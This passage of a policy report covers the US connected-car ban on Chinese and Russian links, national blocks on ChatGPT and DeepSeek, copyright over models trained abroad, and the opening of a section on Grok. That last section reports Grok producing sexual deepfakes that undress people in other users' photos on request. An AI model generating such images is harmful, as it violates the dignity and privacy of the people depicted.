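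A government can deal with that danger more easily by keeping certain cars away from sensitive places. In 2021 the Chinese military barred Teslas from its compounds because of their cameras. Such a rule also covers visiting cars and lets everyone else buy whatever car they like. But it doesn't stop someone from disabling cars on a motorway.

The rule leaves out many components, including lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, although the bureau accepts that Chinese lidar may threaten national security. It reasoned that sensors rarely have their own connection to the outside world, so it could concentrate on the systems that transmit their data. This makes sense as a defence against spying, but is weaker against a sensor designed to report obstacles that do not exist. The rule also excludes vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), including most buses and heavy lorries.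 The bureau said it would propose a separate rule for commercial vehicles.

Software can be hard to trace because companies in several countries may have worked on it. Mema, an association of parts suppliers, asked in 2024 whether the restrictions would apply to "a single line of code", according to AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026). The bureau made tracing easier by exempting most open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. It also exempted components from before 17 March 2026, unless a company with a banned link has maintained or altered them since.

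A carmaker breaks the rule only if it acts knowingly, which includes deliberately avoiding finding out. An honest firm therefore does not break the rule if it sells banned code that a supplier hid from it. Most suppliers have little reason to risk hiding such code, but an intelligence service might arrange for one to do so.

### What the ban costs

The Commerce Department estimated that the rule would cost $160 million to $250 million a year in 2023 dollars, according to *Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Americans buy roughly 16 million new cars and light trucks a year, so this comes to about $10 to $16 per vehicle. Paperwork is a small part of the cost. After the first year, the department expects each firm to spend $24,200 to $48,400 a year on checks and declarations, which would total only about $10 million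 even if all 215 firms paid the higher figure.

Reuters reported in 2024 that the department had forecast that higher prices under the draft rule would reduce sales by between 1,680 and 25,841 vehicles a year. The higher figure is less than 0.2% of the market. The department also warned that American carmakers might become less competitive abroad.

GAO does not quantify the benefits, which it describes as better protection from foreign adversaries and a lower chance of a catastrophic attack. A ban that costs $250 million a year pays for itself if it removes a 1-in-100 yearly chance of an attack that would do $25 billion of damage, but nobody knows whether the chance is that high.

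The United States gives up little through the ban, partly because Americans were buying very few Chinese cars anyway. A 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars, in force since September 2024, had already priced most of them out of the market. If the tariff fell, buyers would lose more from the ban, because they could then afford the cars it keeps out. A country such as Thailand, where Chinese electric cars already sell well, would give up far more by copying the American rule. A small market would also struggle to make global carmakers rearrange their supply chains.

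### Ford, Volvo and Polestar

Several commenters on the draft rule called it protectionist or said it would limit consumer choice. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that the rule affects only products linked to China and Russia. This is a good answer to the charge that the rule favours American firms over foreign ones in general, but a weaker one to the charge that it protects them from Chinese competition, since factories in China made nearly a third of the world's passenger cars in 2023. The bureau also refused to accept the United Nations' rules on vehicle cyber-security as a sufficient safeguard, so a Chinese carmaker cannot avoid the ban just by meeting a technical standard.

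The rule has also caused problems for American carmakers. Ford builds the Lincoln Nautilus in China and installs its software there, so it needs permission to keep importing the car, even though it develops the software in the United States. General Motors has told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains by 2027. It also plans to move production of the Buick Envision from China to Kansas, starting in 2028.

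The ban has also had effects in Italy. The tyre maker Pirelli warned that one of its products might fall under the ban because the company has a large Chinese shareholder. The Italian government then limited how many directors that shareholder could appoint, and Pirelli said it would make the product in the United States. An American government would welcome these moves whether it wanted to protect domestic industry or was concerned only with security, so they are weak evidence of its motive.

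Volvo and Polestar, which have the same Chinese majority owner, Geely, have had different results. Volvo said in May 2026 that it had received an authorisation, although its cars must still meet the rule's requirements. In June the department turned down Polestar, even though a Volvo plant in South Carolina builds the Polestar 3. The refusal bars Polestar from selling new models in the United States from model year 2027 (Popa, 2026, *Trump administration bars Polestar from selling new EVs in the US*). Chinese ownership evidently does not decide every case, which supports the government's claim that it is judging risks. But the department does not publish its decisions, so outsiders cannot check whether Polestar's cars posed a greater danger than Volvo's.

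Chinese and US requirements for connected cars are moving further apart. China will require new cars with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management (Kong, 2026, *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*). These features have ordinary safety purposes, but they also provide the kind of access that worries the US government. A proposed US law would add limits on Chinese ownership that could affect carmakers based outside China (Yu, 2026, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*).

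Bea (2026) reports in *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* that the software ban was already keeping several foreign-made electric cars out of the country by 1 December 2026. Ford had asked for authorisation by June and expected to start importing the 2027 Nautilus in January. The hardware ban will probably be harder to meet. Rhodium Group researchers quoted by AsiaOne expect carmakers to need more time for it because they will have to replace physical parts throughout their supply chains.

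## National blocks on chatbots, from Italy in 2023 to China in 2026

A government can try to keep a chatbot out by ordering network operators and app stores to cut off access, since it can't stop one at a port or dealership as it can a car. It can also threaten the provider with penalties, which may persuade the company to leave or change its product. Italy threatened OpenAI, the provider of ChatGPT, with penalties in 2023 and got much of what it asked for within a month. China controls access far more tightly, yet many people there still use American chatbots.

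### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, Garante Privacy, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the GDPR, after press reports of a data leak at ChatGPT on 20 March. Its main complaint was that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models. In a later decision on the case, Garante Privacy (2024) also cited ChatGPT's false statements about people and its lack of any age check, although OpenAI meant the service for users over 13.

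The order was a temporary limit on what OpenAI could do with data, according to Liguori and Foco's *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (2023), though it is widely remembered as a ban. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT itself, which spared the Italian state most of the work of enforcement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would defer to the Italian government and stop offering ChatGPT in Italy at once, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

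On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions for ChatGPT's return, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists. Five applied to users. OpenAI had to show them a privacy notice before they signed up, find a different legal basis for training on their conversations, let them object to that training, ask their age, and submit a plan for checking it. The other four also protected people who had never opened ChatGPT. OpenAI had to explain to them how it trained its models on their data, let them object to that training, and correct or erase false statements about them. It also had to run a campaign in the Italian media to tell people it had probably collected their data.

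ChatGPT came back on 28 April, two days before the deadline for the first seven conditions. Italy's block had changed the product for people in many other countries too. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that OpenAI had given more information to users and non-users across Europe and, in some cases, beyond it. OpenAI had also added an online form that let people object to the use of their data. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI's answers to many of the Garante's objections applied throughout Europe.

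Some of the changes were weak. The new age gate relied on the age the user typed in, so a child could get past it by lying. The Garante later found that OpenAI had not carried out the media campaign as ordered.

### The annulled fine and the order against DeepSeek

That failure was one of several breaches for which the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, ruling that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland's authority (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's authority in cross-border cases. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) points out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had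 broken the law.

Italy would therefore find it harder to block ChatGPT again. The GDPR still lets any national authority take urgent measures on its own territory, but only for up to three months at a time.

The Garante had more freedom to act against DeepSeek, which had no base in the EU, but less influence over it. In January 2025, the Garante asked the company how it used data. DeepSeek replied that it had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and was not subject to EU law. It had already removed its app from Italian app stores. But the website still worked for registered users, and Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy. One of the Garante's objections was that the data was stored in China.

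DeepSeek apparently remained available in Italy after one Italian authority told it to stop handling Italians' data. In June 2025 another, the competition authority, began investigating whether DeepSeek warned people clearly enough about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make up. After months of talks, the company agreed to show warnings in Italian to anyone with an Italian internet address, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). It would have had no reason to do so if nobody in Italy could reach the service. This seems to contradict Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) obtained similar commitments from Mistral, a French company, and from NOVA AI, an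 app that gives access to several chatbots.

### What the block cost Italian programmers

Italy's block on ChatGPT began suddenly and affected no other European country, so economists could compare Italians with their neighbours. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky of Monash University did this using records of each programmer's work in public projects on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

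The first version of their paper, from April 2023, tracked the hourly output of over 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Data on Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, also showed a significant rise in attempts to get round the block. It looked as if programmers had been less productive for two days while they found a way back to ChatGPT.

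The two economists have since replaced that version with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers over 36,000 users and compares Italy with Austria, France and Spain. They use four working days before the block and four after it, leaving out the Easter holiday. For each user and day, they record whether the person produced anything, closed an issue (a reported bug or other task) or had code accepted by a project's owners. They count users who opened their accounts before 2017 as experienced.

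| Change in Italy after the block, in percentage points | All users | Less experienced | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of producing anything on a given day | +0.62 | +1.93* | −0.79 |
| Chance of closing an issue on a given day | −0.45* | −0.17 | −0.77* |
| Measure of proposed code accepted | +0.45 | +1.18* | −0.34 |

*Statistically significant at the 10% level or better, before any correction for testing many outcomes.*

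On an average day, 23% of users produced something. The margin of error around the overall result runs from a fall of about 4% in that figure to a rise of about 9%. This measure would miss any drop in how much a typical programmer wrote on each working day, but the economists found a broadly similar pattern when they counted the amount of output.

Less experienced users seem to have done better without ChatGPT for a few days, possibly because it often got code wrong in early 2023 and beginners could not tell. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect. Experienced users closed fewer issues, perhaps because they had been using ChatGPT for routine work.

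These differences between groups are uncertain. Of the results in the table, only the rise in accepted code among less experienced users remains clearly significant once the economists correct for testing many outcomes at once. Part of that rise may be a rebound, because the same measure had fallen in Italy by about half as much in the baseline week, just before the block.

The claim that Italy's block halved programmers' output therefore no longer has good support. But the new version does not show that a block is harmless. It covers only four working days, during which GitHub's AI coding assistant, Copilot, still worked and some Italians could reach ChatGPT through a VPN. Coding models have also improved greatly since 2023. The benefit of use (B in the earlier test) was small for these programmers that week, but it would probably be much larger now.

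### Scientists behind a geoblock

Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in searches for VPNs, but they had no daily figures for VPN use, so the share of Italians who evaded the block is unknown. Evasion was probably less common in offices, because employers often forbid VPNs on work computers.

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia and several other countries. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT use in scientific preprints, which are papers posted before journal review. The study used a program trained to recognise words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". By August 2023, the program detected ChatGPT use in about 12.6% of preprints, and use was 7.7% higher in the restricted countries than elsewhere.

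Restrictions are very unlikely to have made scientists keener on ChatGPT, so demand may have been higher in the restricted countries for another reason, such as more scientists there writing in a foreign language. Even among Asian countries where English is not an official language, use was higher in the restricted ones. Scientists are better than most people at getting round technical barriers and gain more from polished English, so the result is weak evidence about the general public.

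### China's block and its resellers

Since August 2023, China has required AI services to go through official screening and registration before they reach the public. Their output must also respect "core socialist values". The authorities punished several website operators in the first half of 2024 for offering unauthorised access to services such as ChatGPT, according to the South China Morning Post.

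American companies do not want Chinese customers either. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking access from China to its developer interface. Osawa's *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* reports that Anthropic has started asking some customers for an official photo ID and a picture of themselves. China's ban and the companies' restrictions reinforce each other, but the motives differ. The Chinese government wants to control what its citizens read and where their data goes, while Anthropic wants to keep its best models away from America's adversaries.

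Many Chinese developers nevertheless reach these models through relay services, which forward customers' requests while hiding their identity and location from the provider. In June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned that some relay services stored data without adequate encryption and might leak or sell it. The ministry accepted that others were legitimate, according to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026). In August the authorities took action against resellers of ChatGPT and Claude.

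Much of the evasion continued after the August crackdown. In September the security company Team Cymru reported that it had confirmed 10,867 relay servers over eight days and later more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*). The increase may reflect a better search rather than a growing trade. In October *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (IANS, 2026) relayed a South Korean report that six of the 30 companies in one Beijing office building were reselling access to AI. The building may be unusual because it is in Haidian, a centre of the technology industry. These figures do not compare the trade before and after August, so they cannot show how much the crackdown reduced it.

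They also don't show what share of Chinese people evade the block, but a rough guess is possible. In one group of 304 relays, Team Cymru saw connections from just over 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong, or about 13 per relay. At that rate, all 80,000 relays would have connections from about a million addresses. Even if ten people shared each address, they would make up under 1% of China's population. In the EU, by comparison, more than a third of people use ChatGPT. The guess leaves out anyone who uses a VPN without a relay, and the 304 relays may not be typical. Still, it suggests that a block can work on most of the public even if it fails to stop programmers and companies.

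Some evaders also matter far more than others. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. The Chinese government may not see that as a harm, which would give it a reason not to enforce its ban thoroughly.

For everyone else, evading a ban can be riskier than open access, because a careless or dishonest reseller may see everything they type. In the left-hand column of the first table, a quarter of use continued despite the ban. If using a reseller doubles the harm of that use, the ban's net gain falls from 22.5 to 2.5.

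China achieves its degree of control with a large censorship apparatus. In a wider campaign against the misuse of AI, its internet regulator took action against more than 2,400 websites and apps and over 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Most of the campaign's stated targets, which included false information, impersonation and content harmful to children, were unrelated to foreign chatbots, but the same apparatus can enforce a block on chatbots. Phone makers' app stores recheck apps they already list, and social media platforms search for banned material. Few democracies could build such a system without restricting much lawful speech.

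China loses less from its block than most countries would, because its own companies offer chatbots such as Doubao and Qwen. The block still hurts some people, mainly those such as engineers who prefer Claude for writing code. Some answers the government considers harmful, such as frank ones about Chinese politics, benefit the person who asked.

### Harms that continue after a block

A block can protect users from a chatbot's bad medical advice and children from sexual conversations with it. It also stops people from typing new secrets into the chatbot. A country can opt out of all these harms, except when people evade the block.

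A block does much less to keep people's data out of training. OpenAI had collected web pages about Italians before March 2023, and the geoblock removed nothing from the models already trained on them. The company could have kept collecting Italian pages during the block. People abroad could also still read false statements that ChatGPT made about Italians. Poland's data-protection authority opened an investigation after the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained that ChatGPT had made up biographical details about him.

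European regulators have had more success with companies that want to keep operating in Europe. In June 2024 Meta agreed with Ireland's data-protection authority to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and a better way to object. In September 2024, after the same authority took it to court, X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train Grok, a chatbot made by its sister company xAI. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such court powers over AI before. But these agreements bind only the companies that made them, and a foreign company with no business in Europe can still copy whatever is public.

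One person who decides not to use chatbots can avoid even less than a country can.

| Harm | After a national block | After one person stops using chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice to the user | Ends, except for evaders | Ends for that person |
| New leaks of what people type in | End, except for evaders | End for what that person types |
| A doctor's or employer's mistaken reliance on a chatbot | Ends, except for evaders | Continues |
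| False statements about a person | End at home, continue abroad | Continue |
| Training on data from the web | Continues | Continues |

A person who abstains from chatbots gives up all their benefits, but a friend can still paste her messages into one. Her decision also puts almost no pressure on a provider with more than a hundred million European customers. That made the four Italian conditions for non-users important, since they let people who had never wanted ChatGPT object or have a false statement corrected. However, an objection is much easier to honour in the next round of training than in an existing model.

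### Conditions instead of a ban

The EU has chosen to regulate ChatGPT and keep it available. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed it under the stricter rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online content. These rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot on the list, had reported over 159 million such users, according to BSS's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine to fit it into a law written before the chatbot was released.

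OpenAI has four months, until the end of December, to meet the extra duties. It must assess and reduce risks to children, users' health, elections and public security, among other things. If it breaks the law, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. A ban is possible only for serious and repeated violations.

Allowing a chatbot on a condition can produce a larger net gain than banning it, even if the condition removes much less harm, because people keep the product's benefits. In the left-hand column of the first table, a condition that took away none of those benefits would match the ban's net gain if it cut the harm from use within the country by 28%. Most people would also have less reason to look for a VPN or a reseller than under a ban.

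But the harm has to actually fall, which is hard to check. Fang Liang of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said DeepSeek could easily change its warnings for Italian users but would find it harder to guarantee fewer hallucinations. Enforcement can also be slow. By August 2026 the EU had penalised only three companies under the Digital Services Act (DSA). A block works faster when the harm is already under way, which is one reason Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026 over sexual deepfakes.

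A country's conditions work best when the provider would lose something by leaving. OpenAI had good reason to satisfy Italy, since authorities in Spain, France, Germany and Poland were also looking into ChatGPT in 2023 and could have followed the Garante's example. A small country that sets conditions alone might lose the service.

According to *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* (Scribner, 2026), American states mostly use narrower rules. Illinois, for example, bars AI from providing therapy on its own but lets therapists use it for some administrative work. Florida went further in September 2026, when its attorney general asked a court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. Keeping minors off would protect children in Florida, but the limit on new models would affect what OpenAI builds for everyone.

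## Models trained abroad on copyrighted work

Blocking a chatbot nationally does not undo the copying done to build it. Developers copy personal data, which worried the Italian regulator, but also novels, photographs, songs and newspaper articles, mostly without the owners' permission. They train a model on these works by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. The finished model may compete with the people whose work it was trained on.

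Copyright is territorial. Treaties give a British photographer rights in nearly every country, but each country's law covers only the copying done there. If a firm copies her pictures in Virginia to train a model, American law normally determines whether it needed her permission. British law applies only once the model or the pictures it makes reach Britain.

### Where firms may train without a licence

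Countries differ a good deal in what they allow.

| Place | When a firm may train a commercial model without a licence |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No specific exception (the one for data analysis covers only non-commercial research) |
| European Union | If it has lawful access and the owner has not reserved the right |
| United States | If a court would consider the copying "fair use", which depends on the case |
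| Japan | If the purpose is not to enjoy the work and the copying does not unreasonably harm the owner |
| Singapore | If it has lawful access, even where a contract forbids the copying |

Japan's rule dates from 2019 and Singapore's from 2021. Neither lets a copyright owner stop the copying just by objecting. Authors in a strict country therefore face something close to a weakest-link problem, because a developer needs only one permissive country with enough computing power to train in. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects permissive laws to attract developers, though it accepts that other factors matter. Most models used in Britain come from abroad, typically the United States, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI*.

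American law limits the use of copyrighted work to train AI. On 29 September 2026 an appeals court upheld a ruling for Thomson Reuters against a former rival in legal research, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The rival had used Thomson Reuters' material to train its own search tool, so the ruling may not apply to a chatbot that writes new text. In 2025 a judge in California found that training Claude on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

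### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, a picture agency, sued the London company Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Getty alleged that Stability had trained the model on millions of images from Getty's website. The case tested how far British law reaches, and the High Court in London ruled on 4 November 2025.

By then Getty had dropped its claim about the copying done for training because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. It also dropped a claim about the model's output after Stability blocked the relevant prompts, as SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* explains. The court therefore never decided whether training a model in the UK without a licence is illegal.

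Getty still had a claim about imports. British law forbids a firm to import an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. It doesn't matter whether making it was legal in the country where it was actually made. This test is simple to apply to a pirated paperback, because the book contains the copied text.

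Stability had made Stable Diffusion's weights available for download in the UK. The judge, Joanna Smith, first held that something without a physical form could be an article. According to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, she did so because related parts of the law expressly cover electronic storage and because earlier British and EU cases supported the wider meaning. Under a narrower meaning, a firm could have avoided the rule by sending a file instead of a disc.

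Getty lost on the other half of the test. It argued that Stability had made the model by copying Getty's pictures, and that the copying and the making happened at the same time. The judge ruled that an infringing copy has to contain a copy. Training on Getty's pictures had changed the model's weights, but the weights did not store the pictures. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, she described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

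To illustrate her reasoning, suppose a student illegally photocopies fifty textbooks, learns from them and writes one of her own. The photocopies infringe copyright, but the student's book does not unless it repeats their text. On Getty's reading, the book would also be an infringing copy because she used the photocopies to make it.

University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that British copyright law will not reach AI companies that train abroad. That is right for a model that stores no copies, as long as the Getty ruling stands. In December 2025 the judge let Getty appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", a point she said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" (Tobitt, 2025), and Getty took it to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The appeal cannot settle everything, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright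 questions* indicates, and it does not cover whether training in Britain is legal.

If Getty won, the UK would have an import rule for AI models without Parliament passing a new law. But the rule might apply only to models that people download. When someone in Leeds uses ChatGPT, the weights can stay on an American server and only the answer crosses the border. A developer could then avoid importing an infringing copy by keeping its weights abroad, so the rule would mainly affect open-weight models.

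### The Munich rulings

A week after the London judgment, a regional court in Munich ruled that a model can contain copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, composers and music publishers in Germany, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs.

OpenAI argued that its models did not store the lyrics. CMS explains that the court found it irrelevant that the words existed only as probabilities spread across many parameters, because a user could get them back in recognisable form. In the memorised passages, the probability of each next word or part of a word was often close to 100%.

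The court also rejected OpenAI's defence that EU law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that this exception covered the copies OpenAI made while preparing its training data, but not the training itself. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the judges reasoned that memorising a song contributes nothing to the analysis and leaves a copy in the finished model.

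Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court treated memorisation, an accidental by-product of training, as copying, and that this undermines the exception for data mining. The objection has some force, because a developer cannot easily know in advance which of billions of texts a model will memorise. However, when a model outputs a songwriter's lyrics, the developer's lack of intent does not make the songwriter any better off.

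The London and Munich courts considered different facts. In London, both sides eventually accepted that Stable Diffusion stored none of Getty's pictures, and they argued about what followed from that. In Munich, the main dispute was about storage, and GEMA had the recited lyrics as evidence. A British court could follow the Getty ruling and still find that a model which recites whole songs is an infringing copy.

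The Munich order also had a geographical limit. It required OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells. OpenAI could meet the storage requirement by serving Germans from another country, but it would still have to stop ChatGPT from giving them the lyrics. OpenAI appealed, and the case was still before Munich's higher court in the summer of 2026.

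On 31 July 2026 the same Munich court went further in a case against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. Suno had trained the model in the United States on six hits, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". It had taken the recordings from YouTube by bypassing a technical lock, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. Suno objected that a German court had no jurisdiction over training done entirely in the United States.

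The court disagreed because of a special German rule for collecting societies. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte* reports that the court interpreted the rule as letting a society that sues where one infringement took place add infringements from elsewhere to the same case. The judges then applied American law to the copying in the United States and decided that it was not fair use, partly because Suno had bypassed the download protection and partly because its purpose was commercial. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that the judges spent 30 pages on fair use, a doctrine unfamiliar to German lawyers.

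The ruling shows that a country can sometimes judge training done abroad, but few authors can rely on it yet. The shortcut is for collecting societies, so a photographer suing alone cannot use it. An American court might also read American law differently. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) stresses that the judgment was not final, and Suno said it was considering an appeal.

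### The EU's condition for selling a model

Lawsuits are slow, and each covers only a few works. The EU also tries to influence training abroad by setting conditions on access to its market. Its law lets firms copy works for data mining unless the owner has reserved the right, which for online works means attaching a notice that software can read. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required every provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and respecting these reservations. Providers must also publish a summary of their training data.

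Recital 106, part of the Act's introduction, extends this duty to models trained anywhere in the world, so that providers cannot gain an advantage in the EU by training under laxer rules.

A recital in the EU's AI Act extends its copyright duty to models trained abroad, but lawyers doubt whether that works. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty on its own. Article 53 refers to EU copyright law, which does not normally cover copying in California. A provider that trains only there could therefore argue that its copyright policy need not restrict that training. The EU can answer that the Act only sets a condition for selling a model in the EU, while American law still governs the copying. It can add that the duty to respect copyright holders' reservations of rights would be nearly pointless if providers could escape it by renting servers abroad. The EU's reading is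 the more sensible one, but a company facing a large fine would have good reason to contest it.

The duty also has limits. An author can put a notice on her own website but not on a pirate's copy of her book. If a provider ignores the notice, the European Commission can fine the provider, but the Act gives the author no compensation. And if the Munich court is right about memorised songs, a provider can respect every reservation and still infringe copyright.

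In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic committed to the EU's copyright duty by signing a voluntary code of practice that includes a chapter on copyright. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the duty, and the Commission does not expect providers to retrain them where that is impossible or disproportionate.

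### Britain decides to wait

The British government at first wanted an exception similar to the EU's. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, it set out four options: leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, allow data mining broadly, or allow it unless the copyright owner reserved their rights. It preferred the last, combined with more openness about training data.

Most of the 11,520 responses came from rights holders and the creative industries, and most respondents rejected the government's preferred option. Creators thought that a broad exception would devalue their work and that reserving their rights would be impractical. Some AI developers and researchers disliked the option because other countries would still be more permissive.

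On 18 March 2026 the government dropped its preferred option without choosing another. It said it would not reform copyright until it was confident that the change would serve both the economy and the public. Some respondents had asked it to apply British copyright law to models trained overseas, but it decided only to keep watching foreign developments and court rulings. A House of Lords committee had just recommended a firmer approach, with licensing first, no exception for commercial data mining, and compulsory disclosure of training material, according to Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*.

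Waiting leaves British developers at a disadvantage, because a firm that trains a model in Manchester risks a lawsuit, while a competitor can train one in Virginia and sell it in Manchester. EM Law (2026) reports that the government, in its impact assessment, identified existing copyright law as a possible constraint on training competitive general-purpose models in the UK. The law may therefore keep some training out of the country while doing little to stop developers abroad from using British work.

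### The argument over an import rule

Many rights holders want to close that gap by making foreign developers obtain licences before they sell in the country. They argue that a domestic firm that pays for its data should not have to compete with a foreign one that took the same data for free. They also want developers to disclose what data they used. According to BusinessCloud, Getty blamed the lack of transparency rules after the judgment and said it had spent millions of pounds pursuing a single provider, a sum that an illustrator working alone could not afford.

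Developers reply that licensing every work is impractical because a model learns from billions of them, many with owners who are hard to find. Strict licensing could favour the largest firms, which can afford it, over new competitors. It would also let one country penalise training that was legal where it took place. A developer might respond by blocking users in that country. The British government is aware of this risk and wants any new enforcement measure to preserve access to the latest technology.

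A country that keeps unlicensed models out can restore at most the sales its authors lose to AI at home. In an invented example, a British photo library makes 40% of its sales at home and 60% abroad, and AI pictures take a fifth of its sales in each market. It loses 8% of its total sales at home and 12% abroad. A perfect British ban could restore at most the 8%, and a ban that left a quarter of use in place could restore at most 6%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because customers could turn to a licensed model that makes equally good pictures. Copyright protects particular works, not a style or a subject, so a photographer can lose customers to a model that copies none of her photographs.

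A ban, like Italy's block on ChatGPT, would not undo past training. Requiring developers to pay for access to the market can do more, because the fee can compensate authors for copying that took place abroad. The size of the fee depends on how much the developer would lose by leaving. A company that expects £200 million in profit from Britain might pay £50 million for licences, but it would leave before paying £250 million. The EU could ask for more because its market is larger. Somebody would still have to divide the money, and some respondents to the British consultation worried that large organisations would benefit more than individuals and small firms.

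Compliance would be hard to check, as it is with software in cars. An official usually cannot tell from a model's weights which works it was trained on or whether the developer paid for them. Even Getty, with a large legal budget, could not show that any training had taken place in Britain. An import rule would therefore depend on the developer's own records, so compulsory disclosure is a sensible first step even for a government that has not decided whether to require licences. Disclosure would burden users much less than losing a model would, although developers regard detailed lists of their data as trade secrets. A full licensing requirement would also restrict imports based on how they were made, and such rules are harder to defend under trade law.

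The Berne Convention of 1886, a copyright treaty, requires each member country to protect the other members' authors but leaves members a good deal of freedom over exceptions. A common rule on training would protect authors much better than any import rule, since developers could no longer train their models in whichever member country was most permissive. But Japan and Singapore adopted their exceptions partly to attract AI training, and they would have to give up that advantage to benefit authors who mostly live elsewhere.

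## The Grok sexual deepfakes of January 2026

People can also be harmed by what a model does with a single photograph they have posted online. At the end of 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in other users' pictures, and Grok produced deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, but a block only stops people inside the country from making such pictures. A woman in Jakarta who has never used Grok can still appear in a picture that someone in Texas makes with it.

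### What Grok allowed

Musk's company xAI, which develops Grok, offered it through a separate app and website, a chat window inside X, and an X account called @Grok that anyone could address in a public conversation. Pictures from the app, the website and the chat window stayed private unless the user shared them, but @Grok posted its pictures in the conversation, often directly below the victim's own post. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European research group AI Forensics, found that 95% of the posts addressed to @Grok were replies to other people.

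@Grok had been able to edit pictures since the spring of 2025. On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other users, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). Demand rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini.

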